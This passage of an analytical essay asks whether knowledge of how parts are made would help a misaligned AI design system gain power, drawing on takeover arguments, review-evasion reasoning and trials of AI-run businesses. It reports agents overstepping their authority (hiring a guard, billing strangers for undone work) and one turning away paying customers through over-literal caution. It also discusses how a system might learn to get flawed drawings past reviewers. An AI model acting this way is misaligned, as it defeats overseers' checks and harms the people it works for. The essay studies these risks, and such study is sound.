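where N is the number of designs, b is the build rate and v is how much each built design contributes to the aim. If every working pump is worth 1 to the user, the effect triples from 30 to 90. If the designs contain nothing that serves some other aim, v is zero for that aim, and three times zero is zero.

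Now suppose the system is also allowed to order 20 parts of its choice. Each part is worth 1 toward that other aim if a supplier manages to make it, and the same build rates apply.

| Aim and channel | Effect at 30% | Effect at 90% | Leverage of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's aim, designs only | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| Another aim that no design serves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another aim that one design in 100 serves | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
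| Another aim that no design serves, with permission to order 20 parts | 6 | 18 | 12 |

The purchasing permission adds actions that were previously impossible, so it can help with an aim that the pump designs do not serve. The permission's leverage for this aim is 6 without manufacturing knowledge and 18 with it. The knowledge has no leverage for this aim before the permission is granted and 12 afterward. An assessment of the knowledge made while the system can only design may therefore not hold after someone connects the system to a supplier.

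The third row may look worse than it should because it assumes that implementers discard every failed design. In practice they would probably fix some. Suppose they rework all the failures, and half of the reworked designs keep whatever served the other aim. The effect is then 0.65 at the lower build rate and 0.95 at the higher one, an increase of less than half instead of a tripling. The user would also gain less from the knowledge, because all 100 pumps would exist either way and the only benefit would be 60 fewer designs to rework.

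### Designs are actions too

A system that only produces outputs can still have leverage, because choosing an output is an action that can affect what people do. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommendation algorithm that can only choose which posts to show, but its choices affect what users click on and may affect their opinions. Similarly, a design-only system's choice of pump drawing has consequences if people build the pump. The term "design-only" describes the kind of output a system produces, but gives little indication of how much influence that output can have.

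The size of the channel depends on what implementers accept. If a drawing of a pump housing has 20 dimensions, and the system can set each to any of 10 values, it can choose among 10²⁰ drawings, which is about 66 bits. All 66 bits reach the physical world if the implementers will build any of these drawings exactly, but only 3 bits do if they accept only eight standard housings. The number of bits does not measure importance, since the system with 66 bits can still produce only pump housings, while a single bit that opened or closed a dam could matter far more.

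This objection means that a design-only limit can't be treated as proof of safety, but it doesn't make the second row of the table larger. Manufacturing knowledge still gives leverage towards another aim only if something in the designs serves that aim or the designs change what people let the system do.

### When good designs earn more permissions

People sometimes grant a system more permissions because its work is good. Suppose the company in the toy example is pleased with a 90% build rate and lets the system order 20 parts in the second year, which it would not have done at 30%. The manufacturing knowledge then has zero leverage for the other aim over the first year but 18 over two years, because without it the system would not have been allowed to order any parts.

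Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment does not capture this kind of indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines a system's affordances as the resources and opportunities available to it. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with the affordances it has now. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it might obtain from its present position. In the paper's example, a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers can still get the answer if it can browse the web and find a calculator.

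The definition of leverage can cover this if C is the channel the system starts with and everything people do in response counts as a consequence. Anyone who estimates leverage then has to choose a period and predict how implementers will behave over it. That makes the estimate much less certain, because engineers can measure a build rate with tests but cannot test whether a company will start trusting its design software with a budget. The company can also refuse the software a budget even if it likes the pumps, whereas it has no such choice about the foundry's casting limits.

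The reward developers choose can make this route more or less attractive. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent would benefit from influencing a variable on the way to its goal. This requires a causal path from the agent's decision through that variable to its reward. A reviewer's opinion lies on such a path if developers reward a pump-designing system whenever the reviewer approves its drawing, but not if they reward it for flow and pressure in a simulation.

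Everitt and colleagues propose a similar change, rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user's original preferences predicts. But removing the incentive does not remove the effect, because a designer with no reason to impress reviewers may still impress them with good pumps, and their trust may still lead to new permissions. The method also shows only whether an incentive is possible, not how strong it would be.

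### Ability and intention

Leverage measures what an agent could bring about if it pursued an aim, not whether it has that aim. Empowerment has the same limit. Klyubin and colleagues write that it "quantifies what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does."

When an agent's aim is unknown, one can average over many possible aims. Song and colleagues cite a theoretical result that when rewards are spread evenly across possible states, empowerment sets a lower bound on average reward. In their tests on four kinds of website, models with more empowerment generally did better at the assigned tasks on three. The exception was online shopping, perhaps because comparing prices was harder than finding the right page. A Qwen model's empowerment score was also misleadingly high on one set of tasks because 40% of its attempts left the test site for the real internet, where it reached many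 different states without getting closer to completing the tasks.

Averaging is even less suitable for a pump designer, because design-for-manufacture knowledge gives it a lot of leverage for aims that well-made pumps serve and little or none for most others. A single average would hide that difference, which anyone worried about takeover or misuse needs to know.

Some rules for AI developers already treat ability, inclination and access separately. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), has separate lists of capabilities, propensities and affordances that may lead to large-scale risks. The capabilities include persuasion, long-term planning, helping people acquire weapons and controlling physical systems. The propensities include power-seeking and a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the affordances include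 access to tools and physical infrastructure. General manufacturing knowledge is not on the capabilities list, but the list is not exhaustive and such knowledge could help people acquire weapons.

In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim and often the money and workshop, so the risk depends on how much the system's knowledge adds to what that person could already do. A takeover would require the system to have aims of its own as well as leverage, and measuring its leverage cannot show whether it has such aims.

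## Knowing how parts are made and knowing how to obtain them

A designer may know that a foundry can cast walls 3 mm thick but not know how to get the foundry to cast them. Such a designer lacks acquisition knowledge, which is knowing how to obtain money, materials, labour, permissions or machine time from particular people and institutions. Two well-known ways of classifying practical knowledge do not separate acquisition knowledge from design-for-manufacture knowledge.

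### Facts, recipes and skills

The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti, in his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), divided engineering knowledge into descriptive, prescriptive and tacit kinds. Descriptive knowledge concerns how things are, such as the strength of an aluminium alloy. Prescriptive knowledge concerns how things should be to achieve a result, such as the clearance a pump shaft needs. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put fully into words or drawings, such as a machinist's ability to hear when a cutter is about to chatter.

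Vincenti also used the history of aircraft to develop a more detailed list of six categories, including theoretical tools, quantitative data and practical considerations. Schmidt (2008) introduced the list to structural engineers. *The Nature of Technological Knowledge* notes that Vincenti found that science supplied very little of what engineers know, and that designing things also generates knowledge.

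The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a different distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his main arguments. One is that facts alone never seem to be enough, since no list of truths would turn a stupid player into a clever one. Another is that if acting intelligently always required considering a fact first, there would be a regress, because considering that fact intelligently would require considering another, and nobody could ever begin.

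Ryle's opponents, called intellectualists, reply that knowing how to do a task is knowing a fact: that a certain way of doing it works. But someone who watches a swimmer and learns "that is a way you could swim" might still be unable to swim. Many intellectualists therefore add that a person must grasp the fact in a practical form. The philosopher Pavese compares this form to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. Her idea implies that a milling program could count as know-how in a workshop with the right machine but not for a customer without one.

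In *Knowing how, knowing that, knowing technology*, Norström (2015) argued for keeping Ryle's distinction in technology. He wrote that people justify the two kinds of knowledge differently, and that a leading intellectualist account has great difficulty explaining how training teaches a technical skill. The language model in AgentsCAD fits Ryle's picture fairly well, since it had the rule about overhangs but could not reliably apply it without tools.

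The important distinction for risk is between knowledge about materials and machines and knowledge about the people who control them, and neither classification captures it. A recipe for milling aluminium, with its cutter speeds and order of cuts, is procedural, but it does not give anyone access to aluminium or a mill. (Such a recipe is hard to place even in Vincenti's scheme, because *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* argues that explicit how-to knowledge of procedures does not fit his other categories.) "This foundry gives new customers 30 days to pay" is descriptive, but knowing it could help someone with no cash get a pump housing. Tacit skill can be of either kind, since foundry workers and negotiators both rely on a practised feel for their work.

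### A ladder of hard cases

A simple test, which neither Vincenti nor Ryle proposed, helps sort knowledge into the two kinds. The test is whether a designer would still need the knowledge if she had a workshop with every machine, material and skilled worker she wanted. She would still need to know how thin a wall she could cast, so that is design-for-manufacture knowledge. She would have no use for the name of a foundry that offers credit, so that is acquisition knowledge. Many engineering records contain both kinds.

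A tolerance table is the easiest case, because the workshop owner needs it for every drawing. If the table has a supplier's name at the top, it also shows who owns a suitable machine, but it is just as useful for choosing a dimension without the name.

A catalogue part number for the pump's seal identifies its exact size and material, which the designer needs to shape the groove around it, and also identifies a seller. On a drawing, the number saves the implementers a search, but a system with access to an order form could use it to buy the seal. The number is still mainly manufacturing knowledge, and it can often be replaced by a size code from a public standard, which doesn't identify a particular firm.

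Knowledge of prices is partly about manufacturing and partly about acquisition. Boothroyd Dewhurst compared the costs of bent and joined sheet metal, and a designer who ignored cost might have followed the bad guideline. But the owner of the ideal workshop could make much the same comparison in kilograms of metal and minutes of labour, so relative cost belongs with manufacturing. What a supplier charges today is acquisition knowledge, and even a quoted price may be negotiable.

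Lead time, the wait between order and delivery, depends on the supplier's stock and other customers' orders. It is therefore knowledge about how to obtain parts, although it can change a design. If one seal arrives in three days and another in fourteen weeks, the designer may well reshape the groove to fit the first. An engineer could give the system the same benefit by providing a list of seals that will arrive in time, without delivery dates or sellers.

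Knowing which shops accept unusual jobs is acquisition knowledge in a stronger sense, because it lets someone predict who will agree to a request. Some of this knowledge may be technical, if "unusual" means casting rare alloys or making single pieces. If it means that the shop doesn't ask what a part is for, knowing this doesn't help with design but is quite useful to a buyer with something to hide.

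An account with credit is a permission that the supplier grants and can withdraw, not a kind of knowledge. The login details are knowledge, but they give leverage only to an agent that has somewhere to enter them, as with the administrator's password in Song and colleagues' experiment.

### The record of approved designs

The hardest case is a record of which designs reviewers approved. Companies have good reason to give a design system this record, because it contains years of experience with what works. But from the same entries, the system can learn either what the foundry can make or what the reviewers will accept.

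Suppose a company's reviewers have judged 500 pump drawings. They approved 400, of which the foundry could cast 380, and rejected 100, of which it could have cast 10. A system that learned the foundry's limits perfectly, and nothing else, would correctly predict the reviewers' decision for 380 + 90 = 470 drawings, or 94%. The other 30 are the 10 that the reviewers rejected although the foundry could have cast them and the 20 that they approved although it could not, so to do better, the system would have to learn about the reviewers.

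Those 20 are the dangerous part of the record because they may have something in common, such as a fault in a corner that reviewers seldom check. A system that learned the pattern would have learned how to get a bad drawing approved. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to avoid this kind of reviewer model. Training that rewards correct predictions of the verdict also pushes the system towards it, because the system cannot score above 94% using the foundry's limits alone.

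A system with an overall score of 94% might know the foundry's limits perfectly, or it might understand both the foundry and the reviewers imperfectly. Developers could try to find out which by testing it on new drawings for which the two kinds of knowledge lead to different answers, such as an uncastable housing whose fault lies where reviewers rarely look.

It would be safer if the record described each fault and left out the reviewers' names. The system could learn a process limit from a note such as "wall 2 mm at the flange, foundry needs 3 mm", and without names it would find reviewers' individual habits harder to learn. But reviewers can only write down the faults they notice. Foundry results avoid this bias, though they cost more because someone also has to try casting some of the rejected designs.

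### Measuring the ability to obtain things

The distinction would matter little in practice if skill at engineering automatically brought skill at acquisition. *Vending-Bench 2*, a test from the AI safety evaluation company Andon Labs, involves acquisition but almost no engineering. An AI model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day for the machine, searches the internet for suppliers and orders from them by email. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to switch the goods, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries may be late, and trusted suppliers can go out of business. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

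Three of the models on its September 2026 leaderboard also took MUSE, Dong and colleagues' test of designing objects with several parts:

| Model | Average final balance in Vending-Bench 2 | MUSE designs passing every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 34.9% |

GPT-6 Astra leads on both, which suggests that a generally stronger model tends to be better at each. But the other two models rank in a different order on each. GPT-5.5 designed more valid objects, while Opus 4.7 finished the year with about $3,400 more, a gap over twice the margin of error that Andon Labs gives for either model. Three models provide only weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the two abilities being related but distinct. According to Andon Labs, the best performers tend to use their tools consistently all year and get good prices,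 either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. These habits have little to do with knowing design details such as wall thickness.

A real shop also involves people who do not follow a simulation's rules. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and gave the shopkeeper agent, Claudius, better records of customers and stock, as well as a browser for comparing suppliers. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses largely disappeared.

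Claudius became reliable at finding goods and setting profitable prices, but it remained easy to mislead. It and its AI manager, Seymour Cash, were ready to agree to a fixed price for a large quantity of onions until a staff member pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also began negotiating to hire a security guard, which it had no authority to do, at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Obtaining things requires knowing what the law permits and who has the authority to make an agreement, and a model could know how to make a refrigerator without knowing either.

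Seymour Cash also provides a real example of a misleading approval record. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. A system trained on those decisions would have learned that such requests are usually approved, but little about what the shop could afford.

In Project Vend, people still made the purchases. Andon Labs later gave agents more freedom in its own businesses. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café whose AI manager, Mona, arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. Mona then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, along with canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Within about a month, the café had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget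 and taken $5,700 in sales. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café was still unprofitable and had fewer than ten purchases on most days.

A Claude-based agent running a shop in San Francisco has had similar trouble. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter who found that its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 after about five months and that people still had to approve its decisions.

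The newest trial of AI models running businesses is also the most discouraging. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models chose their own business ideas and tried to make a profit from real customers. All 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran five businesses each without human help, and that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card.

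| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Profit is a poor measure of acquisition here. Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. It would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it turned away paying customers because it read a delivery rule too literally, so its score reflects caution as well as ability. Fable was clearly better at getting money from strangers, but it spent too much on advertising. One of its businesses, Rescheck Desk, made four sales and still lost $134. The trial also lasted only three days, and many human founders earn nothing in their first three days.

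Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* separates technical work from acquisition more directly. The testers gave an agent a working phone app, a computer, $350 and 24 hours to grow the business. The agent's engineering impressed them, and it made several legitimate improvements to the code. But it spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers, gained five users and earned nothing. The same model had made a healthy profit in Vending-Bench 2, where it had a year to run a vending machine that customers already used.

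When the company repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each $300, none earned any revenue either. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that one, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The testers voided the invoices immediately, so we don't know whether anyone would have paid.

Current models are therefore much better at some of the abilities involved in acquisition than at others. Mona obtained permits and wholesale accounts when it had a budget and a legitimate business behind it. Getting new money from strangers has proved much harder. A pump-design system with someone else's credit card would mainly need the abilities Mona showed, so the poor profits in these trials offer only limited reassurance.

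### Inferring the market from the workshop

Even if no one teaches it how to obtain parts, a capable system might infer some of this from how parts are made. Injection moulding needs an expensive mould, for example, so a system could work out that moulders prefer long runs and that ten parts will cost a lot each. It could also infer from standard bolt sizes that bolts have many buyers and interchangeable sellers, which usually keeps prices down. A stronger system would probably make more inferences like these.

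Names and account numbers are different, because they depend on historical accidents. Nothing about the thinnest wall a foundry can cast determines what the foundry is called or who signs its contracts. They are contingent facts of the kind that Drexler's control of what a system is taught would leave out. Information theory gives the point an exact form. Let X be the fact that the system wants, Y the manufacturing facts it has, and f(Y) whatever it works out from them. Then

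I(X; f(Y)) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the measure in the definition of empowerment. However clever f is, reasoning about Y cannot yield more information about X than Y already contained. If Y contains none, the system can only guess. A random ten-digit account number takes about 33 bits to specify, and a table of casting limits supplies none of them.

Estimating a price takes both kinds of knowledge. A system can estimate the metal and machine time in a pump housing, but a quotation also depends on wages, competition and how much the foundry wants the work. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius tended to quote low prices and over-optimistic delivery times. Anthropic found that making it look up both before answering was one of the most effective changes. This fits the idea that general knowledge of trade is a poor substitute for current facts. But Anthropic suspects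 that many of the models' problems came from their training to be helpful, so Claudius's quotes may reflect a tendency to please customers rather than bad reasoning.

The mathematical argument is weaker in practice because manufacturing records almost always contain other information. Drawings often carry the names of the people who approved them, and a supplier's design guide has the supplier's name on the cover, so a system that has read those documents doesn't need to infer these names. Developers of a narrow design system could remove such details, but a general model has already read about many firms during training. What it learned about their prices and staff may be out of date.

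A system that can act can also fill gaps in its knowledge by searching or asking. Claudius had a browser, and the models in Vending-Bench 2 could email suppliers for quotations. A design-only system receives much less information. If it learns only whether reviewers approved each drawing, each verdict gives it at most one bit, which is about the drawing and the reviewers rather than a supplier's bank details.

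Withholding knowledge of how to obtain parts works best for a narrowly trained system with no connection to the outside world, but such a system could do little with that knowledge anyway. A system with a browser and a budget can quickly find most public facts about suppliers, so the limits on what it may buy matter more than what its developers left out of its training.

### Knowledge and access together

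The two kinds of knowledge reinforce each other once a system can buy things. In the earlier toy example, manufacturing knowledge raised the number of usable parts from 6 to 18 when the system could order 20. Suppose acquisition knowledge lets it find parts at half the price, so that the same budget buys 40. It then gets 12 usable parts without manufacturing knowledge and 36 with it. Having both kinds of knowledge therefore adds 30 usable parts, more than the 18 from adding the separate gains of 12 from manufacturing knowledge and 6 from acquisition knowledge.

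All four figures are zero for a system without purchasing access. Systems that combine design and ordering already exist, so companies can move a system from the left column of this table to the right column without adding to its knowledge.

| | Designs only | Purchasing access |
|---|---|---|
| **Design-for-manufacture knowledge** | Implementers can make more of the designs as drawn. This serves another aim only if the designs themselves do, or if good work earns the system new permissions. | More of the parts that the system orders will be usable, whatever aim they serve. |
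| **Acquisition knowledge** | Mostly useless, because the system cannot contact suppliers. Knowledge of the reviewers is the main exception, since it could help a faulty drawing get approved. | The budget goes further, and the system may obtain credit, labour or machine time that its users did not give it. |

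## Whether it would help a misaligned design system gain power

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. With a browser and a budget, a misaligned pump designer could use its manufacturing knowledge to order parts, but a design-only system has nothing except its drawings. For the knowledge to help such a system gain power, five things would have to be true:

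1. The system has an aim beyond the design task.
2. It understands how something it designs could serve that aim.
3. People build the design.
4. The people who build it do not notice what serves the aim, or cannot judge what they are building.
5. Design-for-manufacture knowledge makes success materially likelier.

The first four premises adapt published arguments about AI takeover, most of which concern systems with far more freedom than a design-only system. The fifth is added here to cover manufacturing, and the reasoning about it below is original except where a source is cited.

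### Aims beyond the task

Researchers at MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if companies build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) explains why they think such systems would pursue goals of their own. Long, complicated tasks go wrong in unexpected ways, so a system that finishes them must keep trying and be good at getting around obstacles. MIRI calls this behaviour goal-oriented, whether or not the system has anything like desires. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, people who get in the way are obstacles just as a wall is, and so are attempts to switch the system off or change its goal.

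MIRI also argues that developers cannot reliably choose a system's goal. Training selects for behaviour, and a system may end up pursuing something that only correlates with the behaviour developers wanted. For example, evolution gave humans a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Likewise, an AI system rewarded when reviewers approve its pump designs might pursue approval instead of good pumps.

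But one of MIRI's examples suggests that a system can pursue a goal relentlessly and still be harmless. Stockfish, the leading chess program, always plays to win and changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes, but it never tries to bribe the opponent because it considers only chess moves. A system that searched just as hard for the pump design that scored best in a simulation might be goal-oriented in the same confined way. Designing one pump is also a much shorter task than those MIRI has in mind.

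In a written debate in 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how long such confinement would last. Ngo argued that humans pursue goals because of emotions and rewards that evolution built into them, and that a system without these could be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. He imagined a system that could do experiments for hours or days but lost track of what it was doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky replied with the example of an AI that has only ever driven red cars. It never needs to drive a blue one, but its skills would transfer almost completely if anything directed it to.

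Yudkowsky thought some kinds of technical work were more dangerous than others. He thought it might be possible to build a superhuman theorem prover that was not an agent. Science worried him more because people have to judge the answers, and because the system has to form hypotheses about the real world and may have to plan experiments. He thought interpreting data that the system had no part in producing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". A design-only pump system seems similarly dangerous, since it models real objects and people judge its work, but it runs no experiments.

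Yudkowsky's main complaint about such limited systems was that nobody could use them for a "pivotal act", his term for something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. In *AGI ruin* (2022), he remarks that a sponge is very safe too. His complaint is a good reason to doubt that confined systems will save the world, but it is not evidence that a confined pump-design system has hidden aims, and a pump company does not need its system to perform a pivotal act.

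The danger may not always depend on the system's aims. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* describes the view that searching for a powerful plan is dangerous in itself, because it is hard to specify a search that leaves out plans that kill everyone. This would apply even to an oracle, a system that only outputs plans. Similarly, a search for the cheapest pump that meets a specification could return one with a dangerous flaw that the specification did not rule out.

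A flawed pump does not amount to an AI takeover, however. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread, with a power-seeking system, which would actively work against the people trying to stop it. A system that does not seek power may still do a lot of harm, but people can contain it more easily because it will not try to keep what power it has. The worry about searching is therefore most serious when people ask for something extremely powerful, unlike a pump.

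### Strategic awareness

Carlsmith's argument concerns AI systems with three properties, two of which are advanced capabilities and agentic planning. A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, which he says include engineering. It has agentic planning if it makes and executes plans based on a model of the world. His examples of the thinking this involves include designing a component of a particle collider. A very good design system could therefore have the capabilities and much of the planning, although people would carry out its plans.

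The remaining property is strategic awareness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces a definition under which a system has this property if it plans using a fairly accurate picture of what would result from gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings.

Knowing process limits does not show a system how its designs could help it gain power. If it knows that a foundry can cast walls 3 mm thick, it can predict whether a pump housing will come out whole. To see how the pump might serve some other aim, it would have to know who will own the pump, what will depend on it, and whether any of that could leave the system better placed. Adding every foundry's limits to its database would not answer these questions. The system could learn from assembly instructions that people exist and have hands, but not how people gain and lose control over one another.

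Ngo thought that modelling the real world was a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations to humans running around in bodies. He found it plausible that a system could solve scientific problems while hardly knowing that it was an AI. Yudkowsky thought that a system might not need to model itself to do science, but that developers might still build one that came close to modelling itself, and that it could then start to do so by accident if that were even slightly useful. Ngo doubted that this would happen without training that pushed the system in that direction. Training a pump-designing system to predict its reviewers' verdicts would be one such push.

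This dispute matters for narrow systems like Drexler's specialists. General models have already been trained on text about politics, war and AI. That is the best support for the premise that a design system would see how to use what it designs. Yudkowsky suggests that a system much smarter than people might need only to produce outputs that people look at, especially if its developers had trained it on terabytes of internet text instead of keeping it ignorant.

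Even a system that understood politics perfectly might find no way to gain power by designing a garden pump. Whether a misaligned system could gain power through its designs therefore depends on what people ask it to design as well as on what it knows. Someone who commissions a control system for a power grid should worry more than someone who commissions a battery cover.

Strategic awareness is also hard to test for. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* instead uses a related condition, situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. A model could know both without knowing how a pump could help it gain power. Yudkowsky adds that a strategically aware system could choose its visible outputs to hide that awareness. Developers of a narrow system can at least check what they taught it.

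### Getting the design built

People commission designs because they intend to build them, and they have already built several that AI systems produced. The premise that people will build what an AI system designs is easy to defend for ordinary products, but much harder to defend for the machines in takeover scenarios.

Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* describes the best known of these scenarios. An AI gains access to the internet, orders custom proteins from a commercial laboratory, and bribes or persuades someone to combine them into a primitive nanofactory, a machine that builds other machines from molecules. A design-only system cannot send the order, pay the laboratory or talk to a stranger. *AGI ruin* also lists a case in which people explicitly authorise a system to build a nanofactory. That case is closer to a design-only system's situation, but it requires people to want one.

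Implementers normally know what they ordered and can compare it with the drawing. If a company asks for a pump and receives plans for something else, it can decline to spend money on them. A misaligned system would therefore have to pursue its aim through a product that somebody already wants, at a price they will pay.

Competition could make people less selective about which designs they accept. Yudkowsky expects that when one developer limits itself to safe, weak AI, less cautious developers will soon build something stronger. Manufacturers might face similar pressure. A pump company that rejected every design its engineers could not fully understand might lose customers to a company that judged designs only by their test results.

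### Judging a machine from its blueprint

*AGI ruin* argues that people could not judge a very advanced system's output by inspecting it. The output would take effect in a world nobody fully understands, and a system that knows more than its reviewers can rely on facts they don't know. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could see every part and still not understand why cold air comes out, because they would not know the physics. A fast, foolproof way of certifying machines from their blueprints would let people trust a design without trusting the designer, as others who share his view point out, but nobody has such a method.

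People can, however, refuse to build designs they do not understand, as a thirteenth-century town could refuse to build a box whose workings baffled it. A company can choose to accept only designs that its engineers fully understand, or that belong to a familiar type with established tests, so it does not need a way to check every possible machine. It will reject some good designs this way, but usually this will only mean using a slightly worse pump or other machine.

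Yudkowsky answers that by refusing designs they did not understand, people would give up the only outputs powerful enough to matter. Any pivotal act that people cannot already carry out would depend on something the AI had worked out and they had not, so they could not check it. He and the people who favour refusal can both be right, because they have different machines in mind. Refusal works for pumps, where a design that people understand is usually good enough. Refusal would be much harder to sustain if the designs that nobody understood were also the ones that cured diseases or won wars.

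In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith distinguishes between verifying an output and verifying the process that produced it. A pressure test of the finished pump checks the output, while an audit of how developers trained the design system checks the process. He suggests that much of the alignment problem is handling changes in how far people can rely on checking outputs. On this view, a company whose engineers can no longer understand the drawings needs much better evidence about the system that produced them.

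The physicist Max Tegmark hopes that people can keep checking outputs even when AI becomes very powerful. In *Provably Safe AI*, he says that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark wants to treat powerful neural networks the same way, and describes work on formally verifying the messaging app Signal, which means proving mathematically that its code meets a specification.

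A design-only system already fits this pattern, since it hands over a drawing and has no part in running the pump. But a proof about a machine covers only a mathematical description of it, and the real pump will have slightly different dimensions and perhaps a bubble in the casting. The proof also covers only properties that somebody thought to specify, so engineers would still need to ask what else the design does.

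A second AI system could check the first one's work. Yudkowsky doubts that this would remain safe, because sufficiently advanced systems might cooperate with each other and not with people. His objection applies to systems much more advanced than ordinary engineering software. A program that calculates the stress in a pump housing has no aims that could lead it to cooperate with the design system.

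### Fewer redesigns, but clearer designs

Manufacturing knowledge could reduce how often people examine a system's designs. OpenAI's gadget still needed several rounds of review, partly over manufacturing details. Each round gives an engineer a reason to study the whole design again, and she may notice something she was not looking for. A system that got the manufacturing details right would give engineers fewer of these chances.

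Suppose a design has an unwanted feature, and an engineer who goes over it has a 30% chance of spotting it. If the rounds are independent, the chance that the feature survives n of them is

(1 − 0.3)ⁿ

The feature's chance of survival is 70% after one round and 24% after four. Better manufacturing knowledge would almost triple that chance by cutting the rounds from four to one.

But the same knowledge also tends to make a design easier to read. It favours standard bolts, familiar joints and fewer parts, and an engineer who recognises every part is more likely to notice one that doesn't belong. Anyone applying Boothroyd and Dewhurst's method starts by asking whether each part needs to be separate, and so has to think about what each part does. If the clearer design raises the chance of spotting the feature to 60%, the feature survives a single round 40% of the time. One round would need a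 76% chance of spotting it to match the original four.

These invented figures probably exaggerate the value of extra rounds. An engineer who overlooks something once is likely to overlook it again, and one who is checking a moved bolt hole may pay little attention to anything else. If the later rounds caught nothing new, the feature would survive all four 70% of the time, and a single review of a clearer design would be more likely to catch it. The actual value of extra rounds is presumably between these extremes and depends on whether different people review the design each time.

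A company can also decide how many times to review a design, however few corrections it needs. It could keep all four rounds for a pump that needed none, though this would take some engineers' time, and tell the engineers to look for features that nobody requested. Many companies would be tempted to drop the extra rounds, since saving that time is one reason to buy the system. People also tend to check a tool less carefully once it has been right many times. These habits would weaken review more than the system's knowledge of manufacturing would.

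### Whether a new machine can work first time

People stay involved through physical trials as well as redesign. New machines usually need these trials, and each one requires someone to build a prototype and find out why it failed. If a superintelligent system could design a radically new machine that worked the first time, it would escape much of this scrutiny.

*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* argues that an AI could not develop self-replicating, non-biological nanobots through design alone. A very intelligent system could learn from less data than people need, but it would still need some, and the essential data about how such machinery behaves does not yet exist. Good laboratories would have to run carefully specified experiments, build prototypes and report in detail on how the prototypes failed. An AI that needed nanobots to replace its human workers would depend on those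 workers until the nanobots were ready. The people running the project could delay it for years if they wanted to, given some cooperation from the rest of the world.

The essay considers several objections. Experienced engineers often design a complex electronic product that works first time, but they build it from chips that behave very predictably when used as specified, and nobody has equivalent parts for nanomachines. An AI might instead try to simulate everything from the laws of physics, but the calculations become impossible for large systems, so scientists use approximate models and check them against experiments. The AI might also disguise its experiments as something else, but the essay argues that most of what the AI needed to learn would be specific to nanomachines, so it couldn't learn this from unrelated experiments.

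One commenter on the essay compared this scepticism with earlier doubts about protein folding. In 2008, some people thought that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later did so for many proteins by learning from a database of known structures. The commenter added that a designer could make the problem easier by choosing unusually predictable proteins. Another commenter objected that AlphaFold 2 still made significant errors and was much worse at predicting how proteins interact. In a machine with many new parts, even small errors would accumulate.

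AlphaFold 2 shows that computation can replace far more laboratory work than many people expected. But it was trained on protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and no comparable collection exists for nanofactories. It is therefore stronger evidence that prediction is possible than that prediction can be done without first gathering data.

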